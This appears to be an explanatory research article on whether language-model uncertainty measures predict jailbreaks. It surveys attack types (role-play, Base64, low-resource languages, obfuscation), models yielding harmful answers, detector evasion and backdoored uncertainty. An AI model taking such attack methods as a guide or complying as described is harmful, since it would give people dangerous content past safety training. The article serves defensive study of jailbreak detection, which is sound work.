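# Does a language model's uncertainty predict whether it can be jailbroken?

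## Jailbreaks, refusals and the question of uncertainty

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to answer a request it would refuse if the user asked plainly. Uncertainty here means how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible continuations. Steindl, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Obfuscation Attacks and Large Language Model Uncertainty*, found higher uncertainty in the replies to a few jailbreak prompts and suggested a link between a model's uncertainty and its risk of producing undesired output. If the link is real, a developer might be able to estimate a model's vulnerability from probabilities it already computes. But uncertainty and vulnerability could be linked in several ways, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

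### How a model produces a reply

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. If "all" is added, the model next gives "the" 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. This repeats until the program draws a special end token. A setting called the temperature controls how often the program draws a token other than the most probable one. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs at ordinary temperatures.

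The probabilities come from training in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a very large amount of web text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it does not yet reliably do what a user wants. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests with suitable responses, some of which are refusals. In preference alignment, they use pairs of responses to the same prompt and adjust the model to make the better response more probable and the worse one less probable. In one pair from Jurafsky and Martin, a parent wants the chatbot to impersonate them to a daughter who is home alone. The preferred response declines, and the other cheerfully agrees. "Safety training" is the part of instruction tuning and preference alignment that deals with harmful requests.

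A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and the model produces it one token at a time like any other reply. Safety training makes openings such as "I'm sorry, but" very probable after a harmful request and the openings of a helpful answer improbable, but it doesn't install a rule against them, so a harmful answer remains possible. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* by sending 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, 100 times each with no jailbreak. One of their automated judges, a language model that scored replies against written criteria, counted at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, though some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. In their main benchmark, the same judge had counted no harmful answers to requests sent without a jailbreak.

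A jailbreak shifts these odds by changing the prompt. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define the attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt by submitting a modified version of it. They sort the responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear replies, where the model misunderstands the prompt or answers off topic (for example, by giving a recipe for bath bombs when asked for a bomb). The unclear replies are easy to overlook, but they matter for uncertainty.

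### Entropy and what it mixes together

Entropy is the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. The two distributions from the textbook make a convenient pair, since one is fairly flat and the other has a clear peak:

| Probabilities | Contribution of each token | Entropy |
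|---|---|---|
| 0.44, 0.33, 0.15, 0.08 | 0.52 + 0.53 + 0.41 + 0.29 | 1.75 bits |
| 0.77, 0.17, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.29 + 0.43 + 0.19 + 0.11 | 1.02 bits |

Four equally probable tokens would give 2 bits, the most that four options allow. A token with probability 1 would give 0.

Statisticians distinguish two reasons why the probabilities might be spread, but the number does not separate them. Uncertainty is epistemic when the question has a definite answer that the model doesn't know, and aleatoric when several continuations are acceptable, so that more knowledge would not narrow them down. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a widely used introduction to the distinction. A precise question about an obscure fact produces epistemic uncertainty. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, give the example "Who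 won the championship in 2024?", to which even a perfectly informed model has several good answers if it doesn't know the sport. Wording also adds aleatoric uncertainty, because a model that knows exactly what to convey can still phrase it in many ways. Nahum and colleagues point out that many of the usual methods return a single score that combines the two kinds.

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, express the distinction mathematically. They compare the actual model's next-token probabilities with those of an ideal model that lacks no knowledge or ability, and define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two distributions. This is the sum of the ideal model's entropy, which is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the epistemic part and measures how far the actual probabilities are from the ideal ones.

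Bakman and colleagues wrote their equation with question answering in mind, but it is useful for refusals too. Suppose the ideal model always refuses a certain request, and that the only choice is between refusing and complying, whatever the wording. An actual model that refuses half the time has an epistemic uncertainty of log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and the entropy of its own choice is also 1 bit. A model that refuses one time in twenty has a higher epistemic uncertainty of log₂ 20, about 4.3 bits, but the entropy of its own choice is only 0.29 bits. The second model is much easier to exploit, yet it looks much more certain. Nobody has the ideal model's probabilities, so experiments on jailbreaks mostly measure the spread of the actual model's output, which is lower for the second model.

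### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a reply that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model, and the choice can greatly change the measured rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested a family of attacks that translates requests into languages such as Zulu, in which models have seen little text. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge checked only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge was a language model applying written criteria for a useful harmful answer. The researchers reviewed 50 of the replies from the open model Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

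An attack's chance of success also depends on the number of tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, conclude that one can compare two success rates only if both estimate the same underlying quantity and the judge measures it validly. They also note that researchers increasingly question equating safety with refusal. A judge that counts garbled replies as successes will tend to make successes look uncertain, which can distort a measured correlation between success and uncertainty.

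A detector gives each prompt a score and flags those above some threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. If two attacks score 3 and 2, and two harmless prompts score 2.5 and 1, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible pairings and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below that means harmless prompts tend to score higher than attacks. Nahum and colleagues' best method for spotting ambiguous questions averaged 0.63, against 0.61 for the approach it was meant to improve on. The AUROC can be used for any two groups, so a reader has to check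 which two a study compared.

### Three questions under one name

The detection question is whether uncertainty separates attack prompts from harmless ones, regardless of whether the attacks worked. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which tracks entropy inside the network, reports such a separation.

The success question is whether uncertainty separates attack prompts that succeed from those that fail. This is closest to what people usually mean by predicting a jailbreak.

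Another question is whether models that are more uncertain overall are easier to jailbreak. This compares whole models instead of prompts. An answer would help a developer choose between models or training methods, but it would not help anyone decide which incoming messages to block.

Researchers easily mix up these questions. Steindl and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests, which is similar to the detection comparison. But their conclusion was about the risk of undesired output, which is part of the success question.

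A detector that reliably identifies jailbreak attempts may still be unable to predict which ones succeed. Wei and colleagues wrapped AIM, a role-play prompt then circulating online, around 32 harmful requests. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, answered 24, refused 6 and gave unclear replies to the other 2. Wei and colleagues did not measure uncertainty, but suppose the role-play framing gave all 32 replies a higher entropy than any reply to a harmless prompt, and that the increase was the same whether GPT-4 complied or refused. An entropy detector would then separate attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 1.0, but it would separate the 24 successes from the 8 failures with an AUROC of only 0.5, which is no better than chance. Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model at the time, refused all 32 prompts, so a detector for Claude could have correctly flagged every prompt as an attack even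 though none succeeded.

Uncertainty may even be higher when an attack fails. Wei and colleagues also sent requests in Base64, a scheme for writing data as plain characters. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not read it, and 91% of its replies were unclear, while 3% were on-topic answers. GPT-4 could read it and answered 34% of the requests. If confusion shows up as high entropy, which is plausible, the most uncertain replies in a mixed batch of attacks would come disproportionately from attacks that failed. High uncertainty would still be a sign of a strange prompt, but the dangerous prompts would tend to produce less of it than the rest.

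The question about models also needs its own evidence. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models that varied in their pretraining data, pretraining seed and the order of later training examples. They sampled 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. Across prompts, the correlation between two models' failure rates was 0.984 when they came from the same pretraining run, 0.811 when they came from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data differed too. The choice of data therefore had little effect on which prompts broke a model, but it accounted for about half of the variation in how often models broke overall (49%, with a wide interval of 12% to 70%).

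Chang and colleagues' result shows that a model's overall vulnerability and its pattern of vulnerability across prompts can have different causes, though they did not measure uncertainty either. If models with higher average entropy turned out to have higher attack success rates, the cause might be something like the training data, which affects how vulnerable a model is overall but has little effect on which prompts it is most vulnerable to. Entropy could then predict which models are easier to jailbreak without predicting which prompts are most likely to jailbreak a given model.

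### Two reasons to expect a link

The usual reasons for expecting uncertainty to correlate with jailbreaks come from Wei and colleagues' two hypotheses about why safety training fails.

One explanation for jailbreaks is that the goals of training conflict. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusing conflict with the first two goals. Wei and colleagues call this "competing objectives". They tested the idea with an attack that drew harmful answers from GPT-4 for 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when they replaced the key phrase with a neutral greeting. The connection with entropy is an inference, though a natural one. If one part of training favors a refusal as the next token and another favors a helpful opening, some probability should go to each, and the distribution should flatten.

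The other hypothesis, "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers a much narrower range of inputs than pretraining. A model learns encodings, rare languages and odd formats from the web, so it may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. GPT-4's results with Base64 fit this account. Under this hypothesis, unfamiliar prompts could raise entropy. Bakman and colleagues describe how a model's probabilities tend to even out when it cannot answer a question, and a prompt far from anything in the safety data might have a similar effect.

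Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of the closed models they tested and claimed only "indirect confirmation". Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, call the two a prominent explanation of a phenomenon that is still poorly understood. They add a third weakness, which is that safety training includes some harmful topics but with too few examples for the model to withstand small changes in the prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for the coverage hypothesis from attacks that combine several techniques, and *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks into the same two categories.

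Even if both hypotheses are right, high entropy does not necessarily follow. Conflicting goals flatten the distribution only when they are closely matched. An attack strong enough to make refusal very improbable leaves little uncertainty about how the response will open, just as the model that refused one time in twenty had lower entropy than the one that refused half the time. Entropy may also be low where safety training does not reach, because there may be nothing there to favor a refusal, and a model that understands the request could answer it with as little uncertainty as it would a request for a recipe. By this reasoning, uncertainty should be highest for attacks that nearly work or only sometimes work, and low both for attacks that almost never work and for the most reliable ones.

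## How uncertainty is read from a model's output

A researcher needs a numerical measure of uncertainty to test whether uncertainty is highest for attacks that only sometimes work. At least eight common methods calculate one from a model's output. They require different amounts of computing time and access to the model, and they can rank the outputs from the same two prompts differently.

An invented example shows the disagreements. A researcher samples four replies to each of two prompts, A and B. Each word counts as one token, and punctuation doesn't count.

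| Prompt | Sampled replies | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Sorry, I cannot help with a request of that kind", and three variants with "Apologies" for "Sorry", "can't" for "cannot", or both | 0.5 for the first word, 0.5 for "cannot" or "can't", 1 for the other eight words |
| B | "I will help you" (twice) and "I cannot help you" (twice) | 0.5 for "will" or "cannot", 1 for the other three words |

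The model always refuses prompt A and varies only the wording. With prompt B it complies half the time.

### Sums and averages over tokens

Sequence entropy, which many papers call predictive entropy, treats each whole reply as one outcome. The probability of a reply s to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, and the entropy is

H(x) = −Σ p(s | x) log p(s | x),

where the sum covers every possible reply. Nobody can list them all, so researchers sample some replies and average −log p(s | x) over those. Steindl and colleagues drew 25 replies to each prompt, with a limit of 600 tokens per reply. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that improbable replies dominate the average because their logarithms are so large, which makes it hard to estimate from a finite sample. In the example, each reply to A has a probability of 0.25 and contributes 2 bits,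 while each reply to B has a probability of 0.5 and contributes 1 bit. By this measure A is the more uncertain prompt.

The sum tends to grow with the length of the reply, which is a serious problem for jailbreak research because stock refusals are often short. *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) compared reply lengths under a limit of 250 tokens. For the open model Llama 3 8B, the median was 230 tokens for replies to attack prompts and 27.5 for replies to plain harmful requests. With the same uncertainty per token, the replies to attack prompts would have about eight times the sequence entropy. Falcon3, another open model, gave shorter replies to attack prompts than to plain harmful requests, so length can bias the comparison in either direction.

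The length-normalised form divides −log p(s | x) by the number of tokens. This reverses the order in the example, because A now scores 2/10 = 0.20 bits per token and B scores 1/4 = 0.25. Kuhn and colleagues note that the division has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Dividing by length can also hide uncertainty concentrated in a single token. If B's replies continued for another 96 completely predictable tokens, B's score would fall from 0.25 to 0.01, although the model would still comply half the time.

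Both measures use only the probabilities of the tokens that the program drew, whereas token-level entropy uses the whole next-token distribution. *Furina* (Wu, Zhang and Gao, 2026), a paper on an attack that also measures uncertainty, computes the entropy at every position, averages over the positions in a reply and then averages over eight sampled replies. Token-level entropy can in principle be computed from one reply, but it needs the probabilities of the tokens that the model did not produce. In the example, it again gives 0.20 and 0.25, because every choice is between two equally likely words.

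In real replies, entropy can differ greatly from the negative log-probability of the top token. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.5, so its negative log-probability is 1 bit. If one other token has the remaining probability, the entropy is also 1 bit, but if 500 other tokens have 0.001 each, it is about 5.5 bits. Papers do not always distinguish the two quantities. Rubenbauer and colleagues, for instance, use "token entropy" for the negative log-probability of the generated token.

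### Grouping replies by meaning

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove the effect of wording. A researcher samples several replies, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities within each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Two replies belong together if each implies the other in the context of the prompt. A small language model trained to recognise implication classifies the pairs, and its results matched human labels for 92.7% of replies on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

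In the paper's example, a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris", "Rome" or "London", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 in natural-logarithm units, or about 1.36 bits. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy stays the same, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 (0.47 bits) because the two Paris answers form one group with a probability of 0.9. In the example with A and B, semantic entropy is 0 for A, whose four refusals form a single group, and 1 bit for B, which has two equal groups.

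Two papers can use the term "semantic entropy" for different calculations. The estimator printed in the 2023 paper takes an unweighted average of −log p over the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) rescales the group probabilities to add up to 1 and weights each group by its probability. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first method gives 1.20 and the second gives 0.33. The 2024 paper also offers a "discrete" version that uses only the share of replies in each group, so it works with any model whose text a researcher can read. It used ten replies per question. A model that complies 1% of the time would refuse in all ten replies about 90% of the time, so a discrete score of 0 does not rule out a jailbreak.

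Generating the replies takes most of the time. Ten replies require at most 45 pairwise comparisons, each in both directions, but Kuhn and colleagues found that one comparison takes much less time than generating a single token with the main model. The comparisons are less reliable for longer text. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked the implication judgments by hand for 120 questions with answers averaging more than 20 tokens, and considered about 36.7% of them undesirable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the grouping separated answers that gave a full date from one that gave only the year, although the difference probably didn't matter.

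A successful jailbreak tends to produce long, detailed replies. Two answers to the same harmful request may contain different steps, and if neither implies the other, semantic entropy counts them as separate meanings. With ten sampled replies, semantic entropy is 0 if all are refusals, 2.16 bits if five are refusals and the other five are answers that differ in detail, and 3.32 bits if all ten are different answers. The score is then highest when the model always complies. If the researcher used only two groups, refusals and answers, the same three samples would score 0, 1 and 0 bits, and the score would peak when the model refuses half the time. Researchers testing for such a peak need to account for this when they choose how to group replies.

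Semantic dispersion avoids grouping. An encoder, which is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, places each reply in a space where similar texts lie close together. The score is the average distance over all pairs of replies:

D(x) = 2/(M(M − 1)) · Σ d(φ(yᵢ), φ(yⱼ)),

where M is the number of replies, φ is the encoder, d is the cosine distance and the sum covers each pair once. Wu and colleagues call this semantic entropy, but the formula contains no probabilities or logarithms, so its values are not comparable with those of Farquhar and colleagues. Like the discrete version of semantic entropy, it needs only text.

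The result depends heavily on the encoder. In the example, all six pairs of replies to A are paraphrases. For B, two of the six pairs are identical and four combine a refusal with an offer to help. B therefore scores higher only if the encoder places "I will help you" and "I cannot help you" more than 1.5 times as far apart as the average pair of paraphrases. An encoder that is more sensitive to topic than to negation could give A the higher score.

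### Weighting tokens and reading only the first

TokenSAR measures uncertainty from token probabilities but gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning. Duan and colleagues observed that a word like "of" can account for much of the measured uncertainty while adding little to the meaning. In replies from OPT-13b, an open model, irrelevant tokens accounted for most of the total uncertainty.

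The method removes one token at a time and compares the shortened text with the original. A token's relevance is 1 minus the similarity of the two texts. Dividing each relevance by the total gives weights rᵢ that add up to 1, and the score is

TokenSAR = Σ −log p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁, x) · rᵢ.

If every token were equally relevant, this would be the same as the length-normalised measure. In the example, suppose that "cannot" has 30% of the relevance in A's replies and the apology has 5%, while "will" or "cannot" has 60% in B's. The scores are then 0.35 bits for A and 0.60 bits for B, a wider gap than under plain averaging, though a poor similarity function could narrow it again.

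In Duan and colleagues' own tests, TokenSAR was only slightly better than simpler measures. Across four chat models and two sets of questions, it separated correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.678, compared with 0.675 for plain sequence entropy and 0.653 for semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did clearly better than length-normalised entropy on other models and questions (0.790 against 0.691). No measure is therefore best for all models and questions, even on the task they were all designed for.

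Rubenbauer and colleagues adapted TokenSAR to detect jailbreaks. They generate one reply of ten tokens, always taking the most probable token, and compute similarity from averaged word vectors. As a result, the score takes little compute and is repeatable. It requires only the log-probabilities of the generated tokens, which some commercial providers return, though the researchers tested only open models.

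First-token confidence takes even less computation. It is the highest probability the model assigns to any candidate for the first token of its reply, so it is available before the model has produced any text. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) use it in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* as part of a detector that also adds a short instruction to the prompt and adjusts the temperature. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to process a batch of harmless prompts without the detector, 396 seconds with it, and 1,568 seconds with a defence that runs ten altered copies of each prompt.

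The first token may have little to do with the decision, which weakens this measure. In the example, first-token confidence is 0.5 for A because the model could begin with either of two apologies. It is 1.0 for B because every reply begins with "I", but the decision comes at the second token.

| Measure | Access needed | Generation needed | More uncertain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | Probabilities of generated tokens | Several replies | A |
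| Length-normalised entropy | Probabilities of generated tokens | Several replies | B |
| Token-level entropy | Full next-token probabilities | One or more replies | B |
| Semantic entropy | Text, with or without probabilities | About ten replies | B |
| Semantic dispersion | Text | Several replies | Depends on the encoder |
| TokenSAR | Probabilities of generated tokens | One short reply | B |
| First-token confidence | Top probability at the first position | One token | A |

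### How temperature can reverse a ranking

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The program divides the logits by the temperature and converts the results into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where z stands for the logits and τ for the temperature. A higher temperature flattens the distribution. It might seem that this would lower every confidence score without changing their order, but Chen and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible tokens. The table adds the entropies of the same distributions.

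| Logits | Top probability, temperature 1 | Top probability, temperature 2 | Entropy, temperature 1 | Entropy, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 bits | 1.01 bits |
| 10, 8, 8 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.96 bits | 1.41 bits |

The second distribution has a higher top probability than the first at temperature 1 but a lower one at temperature 2. In the first distribution, one other token is nearly as probable as the top token, and the third is too improbable to matter at either temperature. In the second, two other tokens are well below the top token in probability, and both become more probable when the temperature rises. At temperature 1 the second distribution also has the higher entropy, so top probability and entropy rank the distributions' uncertainty in opposite orders even at a fixed temperature.

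Chen and colleagues use this effect deliberately and choose the temperature that works best on training data, so their result partly reflects the prompts used for tuning. Temperature also affects measures based on sampling. Wu and colleagues sampled at 0.8, Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1, and Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5, so a score from one of these studies can't serve as a threshold in another.

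### Confidence stated in words

The remaining approach is to ask the model how confident it is, for example as a percentage. This takes at most one extra request and works with any chatbot. Steindl and colleagues argue against using it for jailbreaks, on the grounds that whatever leads a model to produce undesired output will also invalidate, at least to some extent, the confidence it reports. The number is itself generated text, so a prompt that changes what the model writes can change the number too.

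Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that altered prompts and jailbreak-based methods could significantly impair a model's stated confidence, and that common defences were largely ineffective. But they designed their attacks to target the confidence scores. An ordinary jailbreak is meant to elicit a harmful answer, so its effect on stated confidence could be smaller.

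Stated confidence also appears to have limited value even when no one is attacking the model. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. On harmless questions, asking for a confidence score worked little or no better than repeating the question and counting how often the answers agreed.

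Steindl and colleagues conclude that probability-based measures are preferable to stated confidence, but an attacker can influence both. Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, manipulated a model's measured uncertainty with a backdoor, a hidden behavior planted in the model in advance. Planting a backdoor requires more access than using a jailbreak prompt. However, Chen and colleagues built prompts that evaded their own first-token detector when the attacker had full knowledge of the model and the detector. The risk of manipulation is therefore a reason for caution about every measure in this group, not just stated confidence.

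Asking a model for its confidence usually means asking how likely its answer is to be correct. A jailbroken model that gives accurate instructions for something dangerous could therefore correctly give a high confidence score. To detect the jailbreak, one would have to ask the model whether it should have answered at all, but a prompt designed to suppress refusals is likely to affect that response as well.

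### Why entropy does not isolate missing knowledge

Researchers disagree about what kind of uncertainty these measures capture. Rubenbauer and colleagues say their score measures epistemic uncertainty, meaning missing knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classifies semantic entropy as aleatoric, the kind that remains when several outcomes are possible. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two in their analysis. Leaving them unseparated is the safest position for a score that comes from a single model.

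The score depends on how the text is split into tokens, as well as on its wording. If a model gives two words equal probability and each is a single token, the choice averages 1 bit per token. If each word is instead four tokens long and the first token determines the other three, the same choice averages 0.25 bits per token.

Training also changes how spread out the probabilities are. Biéchy and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, concentrates probability on a few answers and makes models overconfident. When they rephrased harmless questions using jailbreak techniques, the distribution of answers became flatter, although the model had lost no knowledge. The best variant reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 15.8%, compared with 3.1% for the strongest existing method they tested. Because rephrasing alone can flatten the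 distribution, an experiment that compares jailbreak prompts with plainly worded ones could find higher entropy for the jailbreaks even if the harmful content played no part.

Semantic entropy can also understate a model's uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question to which all the sampled replies give the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy is low, although the model's internal state is close to states associated with uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that their method can't detect consistent errors. Requests that safety training never covered could be a similar case.

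Even truly epistemic uncertainty may reflect a gap in knowledge unrelated to refusal. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that is uncertain in a language with little training data. A harmful request in Zulu might produce high entropy only because the model lacks knowledge of Zulu, not because it hasn't learned that it should refuse.

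### What several models would add

Bayesian methods offer a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They treat the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, as uncertain themselves, and consider many models that fit the training data about equally well. Liang and colleagues give the standard decomposition:

H[y | x] = E[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x].

The left side is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, each with parameters θ, and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the mutual information between output and parameters, which measures how much the models disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. In practice, these quantities can be approximated with an ensemble, a set of separately trained models.

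Suppose an ensemble has two models. If one always refuses a request and the other always complies, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each model has an entropy of 0, so the whole bit is epistemic. If both comply half the time, the averaged prediction again has an entropy of 1 bit, but so does each model, so the mutual information is 0. A researcher with only one of the models would measure 0 in the first case, where the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit, and 1 bit in the second, where it is 0.

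Cost is the main obstacle to using an ensemble. Kuhn and colleagues decided against one because training several large models is often prohibitively expensive, and Liang and colleagues add that outsiders often can't access a model's parameters. Some researchers also doubt that the Bayesian division of uncertainty suits language models. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) objects that this division does not trace uncertainty to particular stages of generation and reasoning.

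Nobody seems to have published a test of ensembles or Bayesian methods on jailbreak prompts. Steindl, Rubenbauer, Chen, Wu and their colleagues compute their scores from one model at a time. Existing data would allow a small test, because Chang and colleagues recorded how often each of their 150 models failed to refuse each prompt. Those rates are enough to estimate the mutual information for the choice between refusing and complying. The test would still miss any weakness that all the models share. If every model in the ensemble reliably answers requests in Base64, the models do not disagree, so the mutual information is 0 even though the attack always works.

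## Entropy of the reply to a jailbreak prompt

The suggestion that jailbreaks are associated with uncertainty comes from a small experiment by Steindl and colleagues, who found that sequence entropy was two to four times as high after jailbreak prompts as after plain harmful requests. Sequence entropy also grows with the length of the reply, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model was less certain at any given step.

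### Three requests in three versions

Steindl and colleagues started from the idea that an attack succeeds by moving a request far enough from anything in the safety data, and that the model might also be less certain about such a request. This idea is close to mismatched generalization.

They tested this with three harmful requests for instructions, one for a bomb, one for a fake news campaign and one for a white supremacist website. Each request had a plain version, which the model refused, and an obfuscated version, which used convoluted sentences and rarer words. They made a third version by having a language model shorten and simplify the obfuscated prompt while keeping its main message. This version was very similar to the plain one.

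Steindl and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. For each prompt, they sampled 25 replies of up to 600 tokens and computed the entropy in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The table gives the mean and standard deviation.

| Request | Model | Plain | Obfuscated | Simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 7B | 164.0 ± 45.0 | 338.6 ± 33.4 | 212.8 ± 43.1 |
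| Fake news | 70B | 95.3 ± 39.2 | 261.3 ± 28.8 | 121.4 ± 28.2 |
| Bomb | 7B | 144.3 ± 54.7 | 310.8 ± 32.7 | 181.6 ± 59.5 |
| Bomb | 70B | 90.2 ± 33.9 | 246.7 ± 36.1 | 93.3 ± 21.9 |
| White supremacy | 7B | 118.5 ± 47.5 | 389.5 ± 58.9 | 145.5 ± 35.6 |
| White supremacy | 70B | 79.0 ± 22.6 | 287.3 ± 28.4 | 131.6 ± 23.0 |

Obfuscation raised the entropy in all six cases, by a factor of 2.1 to 3.6. The factor was larger for the 70B model on every request. Steindl and colleagues suggest that a larger model fits its training data more closely, so an unusual prompt affects it more. But the 70B model also started from lower values, and its increase in nats was smaller for all three requests (for example, 166 against the smaller model's 175 for fake news), so it reacted more strongly only if the change is measured as a ratio.

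Steindl and colleagues wrote that the link they proposed needs further study because they had tested only one type of attack on three prompts. They also noted that their method requires access to the model's internals. They described the obfuscated prompts as having a low chance of rejection but did not report how many replies complied, so readers cannot compare the entropy of successful and failed attempts.

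### How much reply length could explain

The values in the table are too large to be per-token averages. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the choice of one token has an entropy of at most ln 32,000, or about 10.4 nats. A value of 164 must be a sum over many tokens.

If the refusals were shorter than the compliant replies, length alone could have produced the difference. Suppose a model has an entropy of 0.5 nats at every token, whatever the request. A refusal of 250 tokens would total 125 nats, and a compliant reply that reached the 600-token limit would total 300. Both totals are close to values in the table, even though this model is as certain when it complies as when it refuses.

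Steindl and colleagues did not report reply lengths, so this is an alternative explanation of their result, not a refutation. Their figures allow a rough check of whether it is realistic. If every reply to an obfuscated prompt were 600 tokens long, the 7B model's entropy would have been between 0.52 and 0.65 nats per token on the three requests. The plain requests would have had the same entropy per token if the refusals averaged about 291, 279 and 183 tokens.

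Those refusals are long, but Llama 2 does write long ones. In their later work, Rubenbauer and colleagues sent other plain harmful requests to the 7B model, with replies limited to 250 tokens, and the median reply was 209.5 tokens. Length could therefore account for most or all of the increase on the 7B model if the replies to obfuscated prompts were close to the limit.

The standard deviations also fit this account. They are 27% to 41% of the mean for plain requests and 10% to 15% for obfuscated ones. If many replies to the obfuscated prompts stopped at the same limit, their lengths would hardly have varied, so their total entropy would have varied less. But a sum over more tokens usually has a smaller relative spread even without a limit, so this is weak evidence that replies were cut off at 600 tokens.

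The constant rate of 0.5 nats per token is a simplification. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured how entropy changed during replies from several Llama models on tasks such as story writing and exam questions. They expressed entropy as a branching factor, the number of equally probable next tokens that would give the same average entropy, so 0.5 nats corresponds to a factor of about 1.65. In most cases the factor fell as the reply went on. Longer replies would then add entropy more slowly than in the example. If the rate were 0.5 nats per token for the first 250 tokens and 0.3 after that, a 600-token reply would total 230 nats instead of 300, still 84% more than the refusal.

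Dividing by the number of tokens can overcorrect for reply length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty against reply length for Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarisation and arithmetic. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole reply rose with length, while average token entropy and perplexity, which both adjust for length, fell. A long compliant reply could therefore look more certain than a short refusal just because it is long.

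Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by predicting the uncertainty from the length and keeping the difference:

u′ = u − (α · L + β),

where u is the original score, L is the number of tokens in the reply, and α and β come from the fitted line. The correction improved how well uncertainty ranked the quality of outputs. For jailbreaks it needs some care, because compliance itself makes replies longer. If a researcher fits the line to a mixture of refusals and compliant replies, the line can absorb a real difference in uncertainty between them. Vashurin and colleagues faced a similar problem in summarisation and arithmetic, where length is related to quality, and they added a second fitted line to preserve that part of the relation.

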